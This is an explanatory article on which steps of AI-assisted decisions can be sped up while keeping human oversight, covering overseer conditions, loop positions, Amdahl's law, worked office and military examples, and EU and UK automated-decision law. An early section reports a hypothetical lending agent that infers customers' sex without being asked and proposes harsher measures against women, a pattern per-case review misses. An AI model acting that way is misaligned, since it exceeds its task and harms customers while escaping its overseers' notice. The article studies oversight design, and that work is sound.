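# Which Steps in AI-Assisted Decisions Can Be Sped Up Without Losing Human Oversight

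## The steps of a decision and what oversight of them means

AI-assisted decision-making is the use of artificial intelligence in one or more of the steps an organisation takes to decide a case, such as whether to pay a benefit claim, how to treat a patient or whether to accept a change to a piece of software. Benefit offices, hospitals, insurers, software teams and military headquarters all now use it, in large part for speed. Most also keep people somewhere in the process, often because they want someone who can catch the AI's mistakes and sometimes because the law requires it. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk.

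Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, call expert review essential for accuracy and accountability but concede that it can cause delay, which matters most in urgent cases such as medical emergencies. An organisation that wants both speed and control therefore has to consider which steps it is speeding up, because what is at stake in reading a file faster differs from what is at stake in approving a payment faster.

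### Eight steps and four stages

A decision workflow is the series of steps from when a case arrives to when someone carries out the decision and checks it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital that uses software to look for bleeding in the brain on head scans. The software marks suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding, and radiologists or emergency doctors make the diagnosis. One scan's path through such a hospital, with a few details added, shows the eight steps of a typical workflow.

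| Step | What happens | The head scan | Stage in the four-stage model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Someone fixes what the decision is about | The hospital chooses to look for acute bleeding | Outside the model |
| Gathering information | People or software collect the facts | Staff take the scan and call up the patient's history | Acquiring information |
| Summarising | People or software reduce the facts to what bears on the question | The software marks suspect regions | Analysing information |
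| Routing | Someone or something settles which cases go to a person, in what order, and which do not | Scans with a high probability of bleeding go to the front of the queue | Between analysing and selecting |
| Recommending | A person or a program proposes an outcome | The software flags a probable bleed | Selecting a decision |
| Deciding | Someone or something settles the outcome | The radiologist makes the diagnosis | Selecting a decision |
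| Carrying out | The outcome takes effect | The emergency team treats the patient | Acting |
| Checking afterwards | People look at what happened and correct it | A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses | Outside the model |

The four stages come from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which writers on oversight still use. The three researchers divided the work that people and machines share into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and acting on it, and argued that a designer can automate each stage to a different degree. A hospital can let software analyse every scan unaided and leave the diagnosis wholly to the radiologist. A trading firm can leave the analysis and the decision to a trader and have a computer execute her order in milliseconds. Calling either organisation "highly automated"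 would not show which stages people still control. The researchers wanted designers to ask which functions to automate and how far, because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

The eight steps do not correspond one to one with the four stages. Recommending and deciding both belong to the selection of a decision, but they differ in how much authority the machine has. Routing is hard to place because sorting a queue resembles analysis, but when the sorting determines that no person will look at a case, the software has in effect decided something about it. Framing the question and checking afterwards fall outside the model, which begins with information coming in and ends with an act, but both matter for control. For example, if the hospital has framed the question as "is there bleeding?", careful review of the answers will not reliably reveal a tumour.

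### Seeing, answering and changing

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when they need to reduce a risk. They measure its success by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. To monitor a process, people must be able to see what it does (visibility), and to intervene, they must be able to change or stop it (authority). The patient or claimant also needs a person or body that will answer for the result (accountability). Human oversight of a workflow thus has three parts, and an organisation can lose any one of them while keeping the others.

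*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) presents a hypothetical case in which oversight lacks visibility. A lender services its loans with an AI agent, a program that carries out a task of several steps by itself. The agent proposes which accounts to freeze or send to collection, and a human reviewer approves or rejects about three hundred proposals a day, roughly one every minute and a half. The reviewer can say no, and the lender remains answerable. But the agent has inferred from names and addresses, without being asked, which customers are probably women. In the simulated log, it proposes harsh measures against those customers more often than against others at the same risk, by six percentage points on average. A reviewer who sees one proposal at a time is unlikely to notice a pattern that emerges only across thousands of accounts.

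The same book discusses a real case in which accountability failed. Ration shops in India check customers' identity against Aadhaar, the national biometric register, and the check sometimes fails for people who are entitled to the food. Everyone at the counter can see the refusal, and the state has the power to change the rules. Yet Darapaneni and colleagues observe that no identifiable person bore effective responsibility for the denial, and that the system did not respond to the constitutional commitment to food either. The two failures may well be connected, because an official whom nobody holds to account has little reason to use a power to make exceptions.

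*Don't blame me* (2026) provides some experimental evidence on the loss of authority. In the study, people oversaw a drone that crashed, and only some of them had a meaningful choice of what to do. Those without one felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The parts of oversight are therefore separable but not wholly independent, since people who cannot act may also come to feel that they do not understand.

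Naming a reviewer as the responsible person does not fix any of this. Gaube and colleagues warn that an organisation creates an illusion of control when it gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls someone in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that the lender is still responsible for the frozen accounts, however many of them the reviewer approved. They note, though, that no court has yet divided responsibility between an agent's owner and its reviewer.

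### What the overseer needs

A workflow can formally include all three parts and still fail if the person overseeing it lacks what the role requires. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that person must meet, which later researchers have adopted.

- **Causal power** is the power to change the outcome. A stop button that does nothing fails the condition, and so does a workplace that by default ignores what the overseer does. How much power is enough depends on the job. Beside a factory robot the overseer may need a stop button; with a tool that assesses university applications, it may be enough to disregard its output and report the problem.
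- **Epistemic access** is enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it. The overseer can be unsure about a good deal else.
- **Self-control** is the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion and drink undermine it. So does tedium: Sterz and colleagues imagine someone watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.
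- **Fitting intentions** are a real wish to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees an admissions system may have power, knowledge and self-control, and use them to overwrite the high rankings of applicants of colour.

Causal power, epistemic access and self-control come from philosophical accounts of moral responsibility. Most of these accounts require that a person had a causal connection to what happened, knew enough about the situation and acted with some autonomy. Sterz and colleagues drew on them to conclude that an overseer is effective exactly when he or she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. This also explains what is wrong with the moral crumple zone, where the blame falls on a poor candidate for it, someone who lacked the power or the knowledge to prevent the harm.

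Oversight can easily meet some of the conditions and miss others. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science twenty minutes to check the grades an AI system had given to 82 student answers. The experts knew their subjects but had less than fifteen seconds per answer. Many still tried to check every answer, and found this approach ineffective and frustrating.

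Another threat to epistemic access is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It is most likely when the machine is usually right, because people then reasonably turn their attention to other work. Experimenters have found it among flight crews and doctors.

### In, on and over the loop

Much writing on oversight describes a person as being in, on or over "the loop". According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the phrase "human in the loop" has three origins. In aviation the human was there to prevent unintended harm, in the debate over autonomous weapons to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning to supply feedback for training. These separate origins help explain why people mean different things by the phrase.

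Darapaneni and colleagues follow a usage in which a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop watches and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets the objectives and reviews overall performance. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish "in" from "on" more sharply, in effect by asking what happens if the person does nothing. If she is in the loop, no decision is made without her, whereas if she is on the loop, the decision goes ahead unless she intervenes.

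The difference between requiring approval and allowing a veto is easy to miss on the scale of automation that Parasuraman and colleagues used, because the two are adjacent levels. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then acts. If the reviewer is off sick, the process stops at level 5, but every suggestion goes through at level 6.

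Baum and Laux use a single car to show how the arrangements can coexist. The car waits for the driver's confirmation before it changes lanes, so she is in the loop for lane changes. It picks its own route around traffic unless she overrides it, so she is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking is too quick for her to confirm or override, but she may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand. Such braking runs on pre-authorised limits, which people set in advance and within which a machine may act without asking each time. Baum and Laux treat limit-setting as another form of on-the-loop control, provided that someone can inspect the results and revise the limits. Limit-setting also overlaps with standing over the loop.

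The expert group that wrote the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines listed "human-in-command" alongside "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop". Kandikatla and Radeljić explain human-in-command as ultimate human authority, and their example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's predictions of safety risks in a clinical trial. Their example of a human in the loop is a researcher who confirms the system's choice of trial participants. If the trial has to wait for the researcher in both cases, both researchers are gates and have the same control, despite the different labels.

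Darapaneni and colleagues describe how each position can fail. In-the-loop approval is the strongest control and the slowest, and it turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises. On-the-loop monitoring depends on vigilance, which fades. People over the loop can supervise a very large number of cases, but they notice harm to an individual late. So the presence of a human in the loop is little evidence that oversight works. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) complain in *Humanwashing* that writers use the phrase "human in the loop" to suggest safety without examining what the oversight achieves.

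Baum and Laux go further and reserve the word "oversight" for the corrective, on-the-loop role, because they consider someone whose approval the process needs to be part of that process. This definition is stricter than ordinary usage, and a reviewer who studies a case and can refuse it clearly has authority over it. But Baum and Laux are right that a person who must click "approve" and does so without judgement is not overseeing the decision.

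### Two meanings of "faster"

"Faster", like "oversight", needs a careful definition, because it can mean shorter turnaround time or higher throughput. Turnaround time is the time from a case arriving to its outcome, including waiting. Throughput is the number of cases an organisation finishes in a given time. If a clinic that reads all its routine scans on Fridays starts reading them daily, its throughput stays the same, but patients wait hours instead of days. An insurer that waits thirty days for a medical report on every claim can hire a second team and settle twice as many claims a year, but every claimant will still wait at least thirty days.

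Higher throughput also gives reviewers more cases each day, unless the organisation adds reviewers or sends them a smaller share. A shorter turnaround may come entirely from reducing the time cases spend waiting, in which case it need not reduce the time reviewers spend on them.

A single scale from manual to automatic suggests that speeding up a decision must reduce human control, because every move towards the machine is a move away from the human. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman criticised that assumption in a 2020 paper, available from the STS Roundtable, and complained that it remained influential despite many critiques. He thought that even the four-stage refinement implied that full automation is the goal. That criticism is harsh, because the refinement left open how far to automate each function. Other writers hold that decisions can be made faster without losing human control,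 at least under some conditions.

Under the four conditions for an effective overseer, speeding up a decision can either weaken or support oversight. Sterz and colleagues list time pressure among the things that undermine causal power and epistemic access. They list preselection, in which a tool picks out the outputs that need a person's attention, among the things that improve epistemic access, and preselection also saves time. It is therefore better to consider each step separately and ask whether people can still see what it does, answer for it and change it when it goes faster.

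## Finding where the time goes

Before an organisation can speed up its decisions, it has to find out what makes them slow. One way is to map the workflow by following a sample of real cases from arrival to outcome and recording, at each step, who worked on the case, for how many minutes, how long it then waited and for what. The minutes of human work are hands-on time, which may be only a small part of turnaround time.

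The map has to show what people actually do, which may differ from the procedure manual. *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?* (Mills, 2026) reports that Microsoft's internal rollout of its Copilot assistant lost momentum until engineers studied how salespeople worked and redesigned around that.

The main thing to look for is the pacing step, which limits how fast the whole workflow can go. Speeding up that step makes cases finish sooner or lets more of them finish, but time saved elsewhere may only make cases wait longer for the next step.

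### An invented office

A hypothetical office decides 240 applications a day for hardship payments, which are small emergency grants to people who cannot afford food or heating. Each application takes 60 minutes of staff time. The office then brings in AI to collect the documents, summarise them and draft the letter, but still wants a person to decide every application and to spend as long on the decision as before.

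| Step | Staff minutes before AI | Staff minutes with AI | Share of time before AI | Share of time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 30 | 5 | 50% | 29% |
| Summarising | 12 | 1 | 20% | 6% |
| Deciding | 10 | 10 | 17% | 59% |
| Writing and issuing the letter | 8 | 1 | 13% | 6% |
| Total | 60 | 17 | 100% | 100% |

Each application now takes 17 minutes instead of 60, which is about 3.5 times as fast. The office needs 68 hours of work a day instead of 240, and 40 of those 68 hours are spent deciding.

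Gathering documents was the longest step before AI, but a different step may have limited how many applications the office could finish. If only senior staff may decide applications, and they have 35 hours a day between them, the office can finish at most 210 applications a day, however quickly their colleagues gather documents.

### Amdahl's law

The three steps that AI helps with went from 50 minutes to 7, making them about seven times faster. The whole process became only 3.5 times faster because the ten minutes of deciding did not change. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole can get.

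To derive it, suppose that a case takes time T, and that AI makes a share p of that time s times faster. The rest of the work still takes (1 − p)T, and the accelerated part takes pT/s. The overall speed-up S is the old time divided by the new time:

S = T / ((1 − p)T + pT/s) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In the office, p is 50/60 and s is 50/7, so S = 1 / (0.167 + 0.117), or about 3.5. As the AI gets better, s grows and p/s shrinks towards zero, so S approaches 1 / (1 − p). For the office that limit is 6, because even if AI did its three steps instantly, with no help from staff, each application would still take 10 minutes instead of 60.

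Amdahl (1967) made this argument about computers, without an equation. He doubted plans to gain speed by joining many processors together. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were data-management "housekeeping", which apparently had to run in sequence. He thought engineers might halve that share but probably could not cut it to a third, so throughput could rise at most five to seven times. He concluded that effort spent on speeding up the parallel part was wasted unless the sequential part sped up by nearly as much.

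Amdahl's law is a useful check on claims about AI products. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) applies it to computer chip design, where design software sellers advertise large gains on selected tasks, in one case up to fiftyfold. If a task takes a fifth of the total time, making it 20 times faster makes the whole process only 1.235 times faster. Wang would rather measure the time until a responsible reviewer can accept a change, because a draft produced in minutes is of little use until someone verifies it.

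*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses a model with the same structure for AI-assisted work in general. AI agents replace Amdahl's processors, and the parts of a job that are new and need human judgement replace his sequential housekeeping. Adding agents speeds up the routine parts but does not raise the limit on the overall speedup.

In a well-known reply to Amdahl, which the same paper cites, the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with more computing power often take on more work rather than finish the same work sooner. If enough applications arrived, the office's original 240 staff hours would now cover about 847 applications a day. That would be a real gain in throughput, but it would require 141 hours of deciding a day instead of 40, because each application would still take ten minutes to decide.

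### Why the pressure falls on the human step

Before AI, halving the time for deciding would have cut the work on each application from 60 minutes to 55, or by 8%. With AI, it cuts the work from 17 minutes to 12, or by 29%. Either way, it saves 20 staff hours a day. But with AI, everything except deciding takes only seven minutes, so a manager has few other places to save time, and staff who decide as carefully as before start to look like the obstacle.

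Where the human step falls in the workflow adds to the pressure. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that can give AI several consecutive steps and have a person check only the final result. Adding a neighbouring step to this chain requires no extra checking but makes a failure somewhere in the chain more likely. A human step in the middle breaks the chain and creates another checkpoint. A firm minimising its labour costs may therefore give AI a step that people do better, to keep the chain whole. In the hardship office, AI would gather, summarise, decide and write, and a person would read only the finished letter.

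Demirer and colleagues also have some evidence that work follows this pattern. When similar steps occur in different occupations, AI is more likely to perform a step where it also performs the neighbouring ones. The evidence is only suggestive, partly because the researchers used a GPT model to order each occupation's steps. The pattern also doesn't show that any firm dropped a human check it needed.

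Burnham reports in *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs* that Peyman Shahidi, one of the researchers, concludes from the model that removing repeated oversight can save enough human time to outweigh small losses in performance. This may be right for a sales report. For a hardship payment, the calculation leaves out that the office would no longer have a person who examined the application and can answer for a refusal.

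The freed time could also go to the human step. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb consider work in which the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others, so one task done badly spoils the whole. In their model, when a machine takes over some of a worker's tasks, the worker spends the freed time on the rest. If the hardship office doubled the time for deciding to 20 minutes, each application would take 27 minutes, still less than half the original 60. However, Gans and Goldfarb assume that the worker's total time is fixed. An office that cuts its staff as fast as AI cuts the work will have no extra time for deciding.

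### Minutes of work and days of waiting

All the figures so far measure hands-on time, but the applicant is more likely to care about turnaround time. Suppose an application takes ten days from arrival to decision letter. For six of those days the office is waiting for a bank or landlord to send a document, and for most of the other four the file sits in a queue. AI saves 43 minutes of work, which is 0.3% of the ten days (14,400 minutes).

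The applicant waits six days for the document, and a direct data link to the bank could remove most of that wait without reducing the time staff spend on judgement. If the office skipped the decision and paid everyone, the applicant would save ten minutes of work plus any time the file spent queuing for a decision, but would still wait the six days. A manager who mapped only hands-on time would not see that wait, would conclude that deciding is now the bottleneck, and would press staff to decide faster.

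The map has to record what each case was waiting for, because different kinds of waiting need different remedies. Reducing the work per file should shorten a queue caused by busy staff, but it will not shorten a wait for a third party. Wang notes that producing a step's output sooner may save no time if the output was already sitting in a queue for review.

The average wait for busy staff can rise even when AI reduces the time they spend on the average case. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team in which AI drafts an answer and a person checks it. In this model, an error that gets past the check can return as rework and take much longer, and these occasional long cases delay everything behind them. This result is theoretical, but any office can test it by including returned cases in its map.

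Once an organisation speeds up one step, a different step can start to set the pace, so mapping the process once is not enough. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validation as the new bottleneck in science, now that AI agents can propose new ideas in large numbers. In an office, the bottleneck is often how many cases reviewers can examine properly.

### Planning air missions in 72 hours

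The United States military plans each day of air missions using the joint air tasking cycle, which has published hours for each stage. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, examines how AI could shorten it. The cycle takes 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the start of the missions, a timeline that dates from the Vietnam War. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the study's authors saw General Tommy Franks repeatedly frustrated by waits of three or four days for existing targets that had become urgent.

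| Stage | Hours before the missions start | Length | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting objectives | 72 to 60 | 12 hours | Not examined |
| Developing and ranking targets | 60 to 36 | 24 hours | One current target list in place of many spreadsheets |
| Matching weapons to targets, then allocating aircraft | 48 to 18 | 30 hours | Allocation in a few hours instead of 12 to 18 |
| Writing and sending the orders | 18 to 12 | 6 hours | Orders generated almost at once |

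Allocation means working out which aircraft, crews and weapons will serve which missions, and in what sequence. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compare it to the scheduling that FedEx and UPS do by algorithm every day. They expect software to produce an allocation in minutes, and people to need perhaps a few hours to review and revise it. Writing the orders is methodical, tedious and error-prone. If software wrote them, this stage would take only as long as people needed to review and approve them.

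The two authors doubt that AI tools could reliably match weapons to targets, so they leave that task to experienced planners. Software could still collect the facts planners need about weapons, aircraft and crews, which they now often get by contacting individual units.

These gains are projections that no one has tested in a trial, for systems that do not yet exist. They are based on comparisons with the parcel companies and with Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled system with which 20 soldiers of the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. But the Maven figures are staff numbers, which are little help in estimating how many hours a different process would take. UPS also does not deliver in contested territory, as the paper acknowledges.

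Adding up the hours of overlapping stages overstates how much time can be saved. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that AI could accelerate steps that consume 60 of the 72 hours. Those 60 hours are the sum of three stages, two of which overlap by 12 hours, so together the stages take 48 hours on the clock, from 60 hours before the missions to 12 hours before. If they took no time at all, the cycle would still last 24 hours: 12 to set the objectives, and 12 between the release of the orders and the start of the missions. The ceiling under Amdahl's law is therefore 3. Using 60/72 would give 6, the same as for the hardship office, because it counts the overlap twice. The real limit is lower than 3 because people would still match the weapons and review the plans.

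The paper's figures for single stages suggest a smaller gain. If allocation took three hours and the orders one, the cycle would shrink by 14 to 20 hours, to between 52 and 58 hours, provided no parallel work held it up. Faster target development would shorten it further, but the paper does not estimate by how much.

Commanders would also have to choose how to use the time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco discuss a similar proposal for resupplying artillery units with ammunition. They say planners could use the saved hours to respond faster, or to review plans for longer and explore more alternatives than they can now. But they also warn that leaders who see AI move information quickly may underestimate how many people and how much time a difficult judgement still needs. The same risk applies to the ten minutes in the hardship office.

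### When the map is wrong

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that access to data, rather than software, was the main obstacle in both of their cases. Much of the data a planning system would need is in spreadsheets and slides that individual units keep. In their example, a target requires four missiles of a certain type, and a squadron has two available pilots and two suitable aircraft that can each carry two of the missiles. But unless the pilots' qualifications are in the system, someone has to ask the squadron whether they may fire that missile. A program could produce the schedule in minutes, but planners would still have to wait for the squadron's answer.

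Even the hours in the published timeline are less certain than they look. The 12 to 18 hours for allocation come from *Analyzing the Air Operations Center (AOC) Air Tasking Order (ATO) Process*, a 2005 thesis by Air Force majors Conner, Lambertson and Roberson. They looked for constraints in the cycle using Eliyahu Goldratt's ideas about factories. Goldratt defined a constraint as the place where a local improvement produces a large overall improvement, and advised managers to look for it where half-finished goods pile up. An office that handles information has no such piles, so the majors looked for late documents and overloaded teams.

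The majors first had to build a timeline of the cycle. Everyone agreed that it took 72 hours, but no complete timeline existed, even though the relevant manual ran to 920 pages. An earlier team had modelled the air operations centre as 51 processes and made up a duration for each, assuming they would total 72 hours. The manual's chart showed every process fitting neatly into place, but the majors wrote that it "loses much credibility" on closer examination.

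Conner and colleagues built a timeline from times scattered through the manual and interviews with people who knew the work. It showed problems that a chart of a single cycle would hide. Staff prepare up to five daily orders at once, so two of the teams need twice their allotted staff at certain hours. The draft target list also goes through three largely redundant review meetings. The majors proposed replacing these with a single meeting that the lawyers would still attend, which would save time without AI and keep the legal check.

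Their map also has limits. The manual's times are notional, and Conner and colleagues warn that their staffing figures show only orders of magnitude. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found much the same timeline in a 2024 Air Force manual, but this confirms the official schedule, not the hours people actually work. The majors' schedule also includes a six-hour entry that is not a task. They added it so that the next task would start at the right time, and anyone who mistook it for work would overestimate by six hours the time AI could save.

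## Tests for deciding which steps may go faster

Seven questions help an organisation decide whether each step can be sped up while leaving people in control. The time a step takes is not enough to settle this. Deciding is now the longest step in the hardship office, for example, but that does not show whether it can safely be made faster. The questions begin with what the step does, then cover what happens when it goes wrong, and finish with who is responsible for it.

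Kandikatla and Radeljić propose a coarser test, which rates the risk of a whole AI application and matches the form of oversight to that risk. For example, clinical decision support gets real-time human judgement, while fraud detection gets periodic intervention. This works for an application that does one thing, but the hardship office might use a single system both to fetch bank statements and to propose refusals, and no single rating fits both tasks.

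### Preparing a decision or settling it

A step that only prepares a decision leaves someone free to decide otherwise. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making from Britain's data protection regulator, describes a clocking-in system that flags an employee who is often late. The flag only prepares the decision, because the HR manager then reviews the data and decides whether to issue a warning.

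A credit score can in practice decide a loan application, even though it too can look like a preparatory step. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's highest court, the CJEU, concerns a woman whom a lender turned down after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA said it only sent information to its partners, who made the decisions. But according to the German court that heard her case, a bank that receives an insufficient score refuses the loan almost every time.

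How often the final outcome differs from a step's output is a better guide to what the step does than its place on the chart. A very low rate is ambiguous, because the output may be excellent or the staff may have stopped examining it. Either way, a manager who sees one should look further before calling the step preparatory.

### Catching mistakes and undoing them

Some work takes much less time to check than to produce. A caseworker who needs eight minutes to write a letter needs only one to check it against the decision she has just made. The extreme case is a mathematical proof written for a proof checker such as Lean, a program that verifies every step. The check works equally well however long the proof took to find and however unreliable the AI that found it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but that is usually much quicker than following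 the proof.

A summary of a long file fails this test. To find out what the summary omitted, the reviewer has to read the file, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Grading is similar, because nobody can check a grade properly without reading the answer.

Another test is whether someone can spot a mistake before it does harm. If software attaches the wrong person's bank statement to an application, the caseworker can see that the name doesn't match before she decides. But a wrongful refusal looks just like a correct one, and the office may never learn of it unless the applicant complains. Predictive models can also go wrong without anyone noticing. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, points out that a model's performance can decline when the incoming data change, while standard measures such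 as processor and memory use stay normal.

Another test is whether people can undo a mistake in time. If software puts an application too low in the queue, someone can easily move it up again the same morning. A frozen bank account is harder to put right. The bank can easily lift the freeze, but the ICO warns of knock-on effects elsewhere, and a customer who missed her rent because of the freeze may still be in trouble with her landlord. Likewise, if the hardship office reverses a refusal after a month, the applicant gets the money but has already gone without food.

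### Judgement, repetition and responsibility

Applying a rule is different from deciding whether it should apply. The ICO gives the example of a business that chooses in advance which payment cards it accepts. The payment system then rejects the others, but a person made the decision, so the system can apply it at any speed. By contrast, if a hardship applicant's household income is above the limit but their partner controls the bank account, someone has to decide whether to make an exception, and that depends on what the scheme is for.

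Many steps include both routine cases and exceptions. Kandikatla and Radeljić describe an AI system that processes reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials and passes a report to a person if there is doubt about how serious the effect was or what caused it. But this arrangement depends on the system to detect the exceptions, and it processes any it misses as routine.

Software also makes the same mistake repeatedly. If the hardship office's caseworkers wrongly decide 2% of the 240 daily applications, they make about five mistakes a day, probably of several kinds. Software that misreads statements from one bank might also make about five mistakes a day, but they would all affect that bank's customers and would continue until someone noticed the pattern. A person who reads one file at a time may miss it, like the lender's reviewer in the first section. An AI translation of a single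 letter in a language the office rarely sees carries little of this risk.

Nearly any software that handles every case will fail the test of repetition, so failing it cannot rule out automation. But somebody must then compare outcomes across cases as well as read individual ones. Once someone finds a repeated fault, the office can usually trace the other cases it affected, which is harder to do with scattered human mistakes.

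Finally, somebody has to answer for the result. The HR manager can explain the warning and withdraw it. The loan applicant in the CJEU case had nobody who could do both. SCHUFA refused to reveal how it weighted her data, citing trade secrecy, and said that lenders made the decisions. The lender could have changed the decision, but lenders generally do not have the information to explain the score. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the ICO's report on online advertising, says that an organisation remains responsible for work it gives to an AI agent. This is legally correct, but the organisation still has to appoint someone who knows enough to explain what the agent did.

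A step that only prepares a decision, and whose mistakes are easy to see and correct, can go as fast as the software allows. If its mistakes are hard to see or likely to repeat, it can still go faster with a check designed to find them. A step that decides what someone is entitled to, requires judgement and is hard to undo in time should go at the pace of the person responsible for it. Counting passes and failures would be a poor way to combine the answers to these tests.

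### When the time saved is worth the mistakes

For steps that fall between these cases, a simple calculation helps. Suppose that a faster version of a step saves time worth V on each case. It also raises the share of cases with an error by e. People catch a share c of those extra errors before they do harm, and each of the rest causes a loss L. Over N cases, the office gains NV and loses N × e × (1 − c) × L. Dividing by N gives the rule that the faster step pays when

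V > e × (1 − c) × L

or, in words, when the value of the time saved exceeds the added error rate times the share not caught times the loss per error.

If staff time in the hardship office costs $30 an hour, a minute is worth 50 cents. The other figures here are assumptions.

| | Drafting letters with AI | Removing the person from deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes saved | 7 | 10 |
| Value of the time saved | $3.50 | $5.00 |
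| Added error rate | 2% | 2% |
| Share not caught | 10% | 100% |
| Loss per error | $50 | $2,000 |
| Added loss per application | $0.10 | $40.00 |
| Net result per application | $3.40 gained | $35.00 lost |

Over a day's 240 applications, drafting letters with AI gains the office $816, while removing the person from deciding loses it $8,400. Both changes add the same error rate, but a bad decision costs much more than a bad letter. A caseworker also usually catches a bad letter, while nobody is left to catch a bad decision.

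One test is how wrong the assumptions would have to be to change the answer. If nobody caught any of the bad letters, the added loss would be $1, still well below $3.50. The one-minute check is still worth keeping because it costs 50 cents and prevents 90 cents of losses. Removing the person from deciding would break even only if the added error rate fell to 0.25% (one application in 400) or if someone caught seven out of eight mistakes in time.

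The share of errors that staff catch is probably the hardest of these numbers to know, because an error that everyone misses leaves no record. An office that assumes its staff catch 90% of errors can make almost any step look safe.

### What the rule leaves out

The office gains the $5 of saved time, but the applicant bears most of the $2,000 loss. Suppose a manager counts only what a mistake costs the office, say $100 to handle an appeal. Even if every wrongly refused applicant appealed, the office would lose $2 per application, so removing the human reviewer would seem to save money. It would seem to save more if many of those applicants gave up instead of appealing.

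Waiting also hurts the applicant. If removing the human reviewer saved her a day in the queue, that day would need to be worth more than $35 to her to change the result. It might be if she had no food in the house. But the office could save her the same day without accepting the extra mistakes by hiring enough reviewers to clear the queue.

A harder problem is that the rule counts only *added* errors. If the software made fewer mistakes than the caseworkers, e would be negative, and the rule would favour removing the person however great the loss from each error. That is a serious argument for using the software, and an office should not dismiss it out of loyalty to its procedures, but it is not conclusive. An applicant who is entitled to a payment has a right to it, and savings on other people's files do not compensate her for a wrongful refusal. A public office also needs legitimacy, and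 people have more reason to accept a refusal if an official considered their case and can explain the decision. Some losses, such as a child's week without heating, also have no obvious price.

It seems better to treat rights and legitimacy as limits on what the office may do than to account for them by raising L, which would make the result depend on a figure that nobody can defend. The office can then use the rule to choose among the remaining options.

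### Where European law limits the choice

The law already sets some of these limits for many decisions about individuals. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union reads this as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes the right.

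An organisation may automate the decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where it relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. An EU hardship office therefore could not remove the human decision-maker merely because the calculations were correct, and would most likely need a law that allowed automation.

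The dispute in the SCHUFA case was over which act counted as the decision, because Article 22 would not apply to SCHUFA if only the bank's refusal did. The CJEU held that "decision" is broad enough to cover calculating a score, and that the score affected people significantly because lenders drew strongly on it. Treating the score as a preparatory act would also have left a gap in protection, since the agency would not have owed the applicant an explanation and the bank could not have given one. Calculating a score is therefore an automated decision when the score plays a determining role in granting credit, and it is unlawful unless an exception applies. The German court doubted that German law supplied an exception, because that law regulated how lenders use scores and not how agencies calculate them.

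The ruling depends heavily on its facts. According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), it was unclear whether a score could be a decision, and the judges relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. If bank staff had often lent to people with poor scores, the outcome might have been different. The case also concerned a score that one company passed to another. Even so, an office whose staff almost always follow a recommendation would be unwise to rely on calling it "preparatory".

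Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it in a package called the Digital Omnibus, and EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop that change. The Council of the EU announced an agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026), but that is a stage in the negotiations. The existing rules remain in force until there is a final text, according to *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) by the law firm NautaDutilh.

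### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

British law inherited Article 22 and has since loosened it. Part 5 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". In general, an organisation may now let software alone make a significant decision about someone, provided that it informs the person and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

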